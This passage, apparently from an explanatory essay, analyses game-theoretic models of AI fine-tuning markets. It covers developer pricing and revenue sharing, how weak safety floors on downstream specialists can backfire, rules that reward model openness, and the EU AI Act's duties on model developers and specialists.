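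In their model, G sets one price for each unit of training data and another for each use of the finished model. The specialists choose how much data to use, see each other's quality and then set the prices they charge consumers. Consumers respond to each product's price and quality, and to how these compare with the other product's.

Stronger price competition can leave consumers worse off. It lowers the specialists' profit on each sale, so they gain less from attracting customers with better quality and do less fine-tuning. G responds by cutting its fine-tuning price, which restores some of the lost quality. Consumers gain overall if computing and data preparation costs are high, but if those costs are low, quality falls so much that consumers are worse off despite the lower prices.

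Stronger competition over quality always benefits consumers in this model. It also raises G's profit and reduces the specialists' profits, because they spend more on fine-tuning to keep up with each other. In the original game, a specialist never has to improve its product to keep up with another specialist.

G's price for training data can also change a specialist from a contributor to a free-rider because, like m in the earlier example, it gives the first improvement a cost. A revenue share below 100% can't do this when the specialist's own costs are purely quadratic.

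Neither Xu and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues let G choose how good its general-purpose model will be. Their models represent prices and competition more realistically, but they leave out this investment decision, which is central to the fine-tuning game.

### How developers charge

Usage fees are closer than revenue sharing to how developers sell models to most customers. Qian and colleagues cite 2024 OpenAI prices of $6 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for fine-tuning its Davinci model and $12 per million for using the result. A developer can easily count tokens, but it would need access to a customer's accounts to collect a share of revenue. The customer takes more risk with usage fees, because it owes them even if its product earns little.

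Revenue sharing exists in large partnerships. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI products on its cloud, much as D pays G in the game. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft stopped paying this share in exchange for giving up its exclusive right to sell the models. Such a trade can't happen in the game because every specialist is already the only one in its field.

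OpenAI also pays Microsoft. According to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, these payments will continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20%. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI and its main cloud supplier, so these payments don't correspond neatly to δ.

Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* cites an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, which implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid about $135 billion. If that is right, OpenAI will reach the cap and then keep all further revenue. The arrangement would work much like a fixed fee of $38 billion, which discourages investment less than an uncapped 20% share.

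*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing, although its customers can leave at any time. In the fine-tuning game, specialists agree to terms before G spends anything. A developer in Anthropic's position spends before it knows which customers will stay, so it has a strong reason to want the lock-in that Xu and colleagues describe.

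## Adding a regulator: safety floors and openness rules

The 2024 paper only suggests that the game could help with regulation. Laufer and colleagues added a regulator in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They posted this paper in March 2025, revised it that June and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 July 2026.

The product now has a level of safety, β, as well as performance, α. In the PNAS version, Laufer and colleagues define safety investments as those that reduce the probability or severity of harm, such as output filters and research into unsafe uses. G brings safety to β₀, and D then brings it to β₁. Before either firm invests, the regulator announces two safety floors. G's model must have safety of at least θ_G when G hands it over, and the final product must have at least θ_D. Because the second floor applies to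 the whole product, D has to contribute more if G contributes less.

### How a floor can make a product less safe

The simplest version leaves out performance, so customers pay only for safety. Suppose revenue equals β₁, the firms split it evenly, and their costs are β₀² and (β₁ − β₀)². The table shows the outcomes under several rules if the split stays even.

| Floors | G's safety investment (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | G's profit | D's profit |
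|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| θ_D = 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| θ_D = 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| θ_G = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| θ_G = 0.5 and θ_D = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.49 changes G's incentives, even though the firms already provide 0.5. Without the floor, D adds 0.25 whatever G does, so if G cuts its investment by 0.02, the final product also loses 0.02. With the floor, the product loses only 0.01, because D has to make up the rest. G loses 0.005 in revenue but saves almost 0.01 in costs. Once the product is at the floor, further cuts don't reduce G's revenue, so G keeps cutting until it invests nothing. D then supplies the whole 0.49 and earns barely more than it would by walking away.

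The same thing happens for any θ_D between 0.375 and 0.5. Safety falls most, by a quarter, when the floor is just above 0.375. If the floor is below 0.375, a product that only just complies would bring in too little revenue, so G keeps investing 0.25 and the rule has no effect. A floor above 0.5 raises safety.

Laufer and colleagues call a floor that lowers safety "backfiring". Their Theorem 3.1 shows that some floor on the specialist backfires in every game with safety alone, quadratic costs and a split that gives both firms some revenue. This floor is below the safety level that the firms would reach without a rule. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when G's share of the revenue is small. In the example, if G gets 10%, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 backfire.

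### What happens if the firms renegotiate

In the March 2025 version, the firms bargain over δ after they learn the regulator's rule. An appendix has an example with a safety floor of 0.49, where the firms bargain under the largest-sum rule. They raise G's share of revenue from 50% to 87.75%, which leaves D so little that G has to do half of the safety work to keep D in the deal. G invests 0.245 and earns about 0.37, D earns nothing, and safety is still 0.49.

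D has little reason to sign such a contract. Laufer and colleagues report that the floor also backfires under the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. In the example, G gets about 25.5% of the revenue under both the Nash and egalitarian rules. G then invests nothing, and each firm earns 0.125, a third less than without a floor. So when the firms can renegotiate, a weak floor can hurt both firms and their customers, and G may have no reason to lobby for it.

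### Why both firms can gain from a stricter rule

In the last row of the table, the two floors lead both firms to invest twice as much as they would under revenue sharing without a rule, and both earn more. A single owner of both firms would choose the same investments.

The firms can't reach this outcome by promising each other to invest more. If G has already invested 0.5, D earns 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25 but only 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. So G ignores the promise, as in the basic game. The regulation works as a commitment device because it makes the promise binding.

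Theorem 3.2 generalizes this to every game that Theorem 3.1 covers. The regulator sets θ_G above G's usual investment by ε and θ_D above the usual final safety by 2ε. Each firm then adds ε more safety than before, pays for its own increase, and gets its share of the revenue from both increases. G's profit changes by δrε − c₀ε² and D's by (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε², where r is the revenue from each unit of safety. Both changes are positive if ε is small enough. In the example, both firms gain for any ε below 0.5. At 0.5, safety has tripled to 1.5 and each firm is back to earning 0.1875.

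Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. Judging by the table, a developer that supports strict rules for its customers may instead just want them to do more of the work. G earns 0.25 when the rule covers both firms, but 0.414 when the regulator sets θ_D = 1 and does not regulate G. The best rule for G in this example is a floor of 1.125 on the specialist, which gives G about 0.42 and D nothing.

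A strict floor on D alone makes the product as safe as the pair of floors does. Covering both firms achieves that safety at a lower total cost, so their combined profit is 0.5 instead of 0.414. It also leaves D with some profit, which matters because a specialist that earns exactly zero will drop out as soon as it faces any cost the regulator overlooked.

### Adding performance

The June 2025 revision drops bargaining from the order of play and treats δ as given, although it still tests whether bargaining prevents backfiring. It also proves the main results for products with both performance and safety. Laufer and colleagues show that every quadratic-cost game in which both firms would invest in both attributes without a rule has some floor on the specialist that backfires. The theorem as stated puts this floor just below G's own investment, apparently by mistake. In the example above, that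 would be just under 0.25, where a floor has no effect. The argument works for a floor just below the final level of safety.

The result about mutual gains also assumes that neither safety work nor performance work makes the other much cheaper. Otherwise, the firms may already invest so much in both that this kind of rule doesn't raise their profits.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 two-attribute games by computer, combining 507 pairs of floors with 98 revenue splits. All the games used the same costs and the same prices for safety and performance, so the results show how one imaginary market responds to many floors but can't show how common backfiring is across markets. Some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining rules tested (largest-sum, Nash and egalitarian), and a cluster of others raised both firms' profits. The highest total profit again came from θ_G = 0.5 and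 θ_D = 1.

The PNAS version has more caveats. In it, Laufer and colleagues stress that their examples are not calibrated to any actual regulation and that the range of harmful floors "can be narrow".

### What the backfiring result depends on

The harmful floors are all below the level of safety that the market already provides, so a regulator that can measure this level can avoid them by setting the floor above it. This is harder when one floor covers many fields, because it may be strict for one and weak for another. In an example from the March 2025 version, Laufer and colleagues give three specialists the same floor of 1.2, and safety falls in two of their fields. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the generalist avoids the problem.

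For a weak floor to backfire, the market must also provide some safety without it. If customers won't pay for safety, neither firm invests in it, so there is none for a floor to reduce. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from them. In a market like that, a floor can't benefit both firms either, because extra safety costs money and brings in no revenue. So the firms have most to gain from regulation in the same markets where a badly chosen floor can do harm.

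I find it harder to accept that the firms' safety work is interchangeable.

In the game, D can make up for anything G leaves out, at a cost that depends only on the size of the gap. In practice, a hospital software company can filter a model's answers, but it can't remove dangerous material from the model's training data. Where D can't replace G's work, D can't meet the floor without G, so G can't pass the job on. D's work can also undo G's, because fine-tuning for performance can weaken a model's safeguards, especially when its weights are public. Laufer and colleagues note this risk, but their game doesn't include it.

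A safety floor can be harmful even when enforcement is imperfect. Suppose D could ignore the floor of 0.49 and pay an expected fine of 0.01. G could no longer invest nothing, because D would then prefer the fine. But G could still cut its investment from 0.25 to 0.14, and D would be just willing to comply, so safety would again be 0.49. A smaller fine narrows the range of harmful floors but doesn't eliminate it.

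The profits in the table leave out harm to anyone other than the firms and their customers. If an unsafe product can injure outsiders, the best floor may be well above the one that maximizes profit. In the example, no product reaches the market if θ_D is above 2, which could be the right outcome if the harm is severe enough.

### Which firms to regulate, and how strictly

In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer argues for asking what each company behind a product needs to contribute, and how a rule for one changes what the others do, rather than debating which single actor is best placed to prevent harm. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, quotes him describing regulation of specialists alone as a tool for the generalist to "offload the safety burden". That headline is broader than the theorem, since many weak floors have no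 effect.

The view that Laufer criticizes has a long history in law, where the "least-cost avoider" is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists assigning responsibility to this party as one factor that should shape a policy, but also warns that rules further up the chain are blunter. The disagreement depends partly on how the cost of safety rises as a firm does more. If each unit always costs a firm the same amount, the firm with the lower cost should do all the work. The game instead uses quadratic costs, so the first units cost both firms little and both should do some of the work.

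Others defend weak rules as a start. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) would prefer an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, but he thinks light-touch rules may be easier to pass in the meantime. He considers how such rules could reduce the risk of extinction and what their downsides are. Arbel looks at safety incentives during what he calls a "regulatory drought".

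The game can't show whether a weak rule helps or hinders a stricter one later, because the regulator acts only once. A weak rule may give a regulator the staff, data and legal experience it needs for a stricter rule, or it could satisfy the public and delay a better one. A weak rule could also require companies to report accidents, which isn't a safety floor. The backfiring result is a good reason to check how a minimum standard affects suppliers, but it isn't evidence against weak regulation in general.

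### Rules that reward openness

Regulators can also treat open models more leniently than closed ones. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game to study this. G has already built a model with performance α₀ and now chooses its openness, ω. A value near 0 means customers can only use the model through G's own service, and 1 means G publishes everything and doesn't restrict its use.

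A more open model is cheaper for D to adapt, but D pays more of the cost of running it. G loses revenue it could have earned from access fees but gains some reputation. The regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, and G bears a regulatory cost, p, if its model falls below it. Qiu and colleagues call p a penalty, but it can also represent paperwork that open models avoid.

The table shows some results from their formulas, using a reputation gain of 0.1 and a running cost of 0.01 per unit of performance, both from their illustrations. The revenue splits are chosen to show how the rule works and are not bargaining solutions.

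| Base performance (α₀) | Threshold and penalty | G's share (δ) | G's choice | Final performance | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.5 | closed | 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | θ = 0.4, p = 0.02 | 0.8 | ω = 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.078 |
| 1 | none | 0.5 | closed | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | θ = 0.2, p = 0.3 | 0.5 | ω = 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 | θ = 0.2, p = 0.1 | 0.5 | closed | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

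When the base model is weak, a rule that penalizes G for keeping it closed can help both firms. Opening the model lets D double its performance, and a higher share lets G benefit from the improvement. Without the penalty, G would take its 80% share and keep the model closed, earning 0.079 and leaving D with 0.02, so D wouldn't agree to that share. The penalty makes G's promise to open the model believable, much as the safety floors make D's promise to invest believable.

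A strong model already earns substantial revenue from customers who pay for access. Opening it adds little performance, so a penalty large enough to make G open it mostly shifts profit from G to D. If the penalty is smaller, G keeps the model closed and pays it, and D gains nothing. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, G may not release the model at all. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators adjust the rules as models improve.

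The paper's analysis treats p purely as a loss when G stays closed, but the public may benefit if G spends that money on documenting risks. The paper also acknowledges that its analysis leaves out the safety risks of more capable AI models. A regulator would have to weigh those risks against the gains from openness, particularly if specialists can remove an open model's safeguards.

### The European Union's rules

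The EU's AI Act has an exemption of this kind. According to Qiu and colleagues, it exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements unless the developer makes money from them. A developer that takes a share of a specialist's revenue could therefore lose the exemption, no matter how open its model is.

The Act puts duties on both kinds of firm. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, and developers of the most capable ones also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that supply AI for high-risk uses, such as some medical devices, have separate requirements. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a specialist generally also takes on a model developer's duties if modifying a model takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Those duties cover only the modification. Cursor used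 an estimated three times the base model's computing to develop Composer 2, which would be far above the threshold.

This is closer to a pair of floors than to a rule for specialists alone. But for most general-purpose models, the developer must provide documentation and doesn't have to meet a minimum level of safety. In the game, θ_G is close to zero for those models, and a specialist in a high-risk field may still have to make up for what the developer left out.
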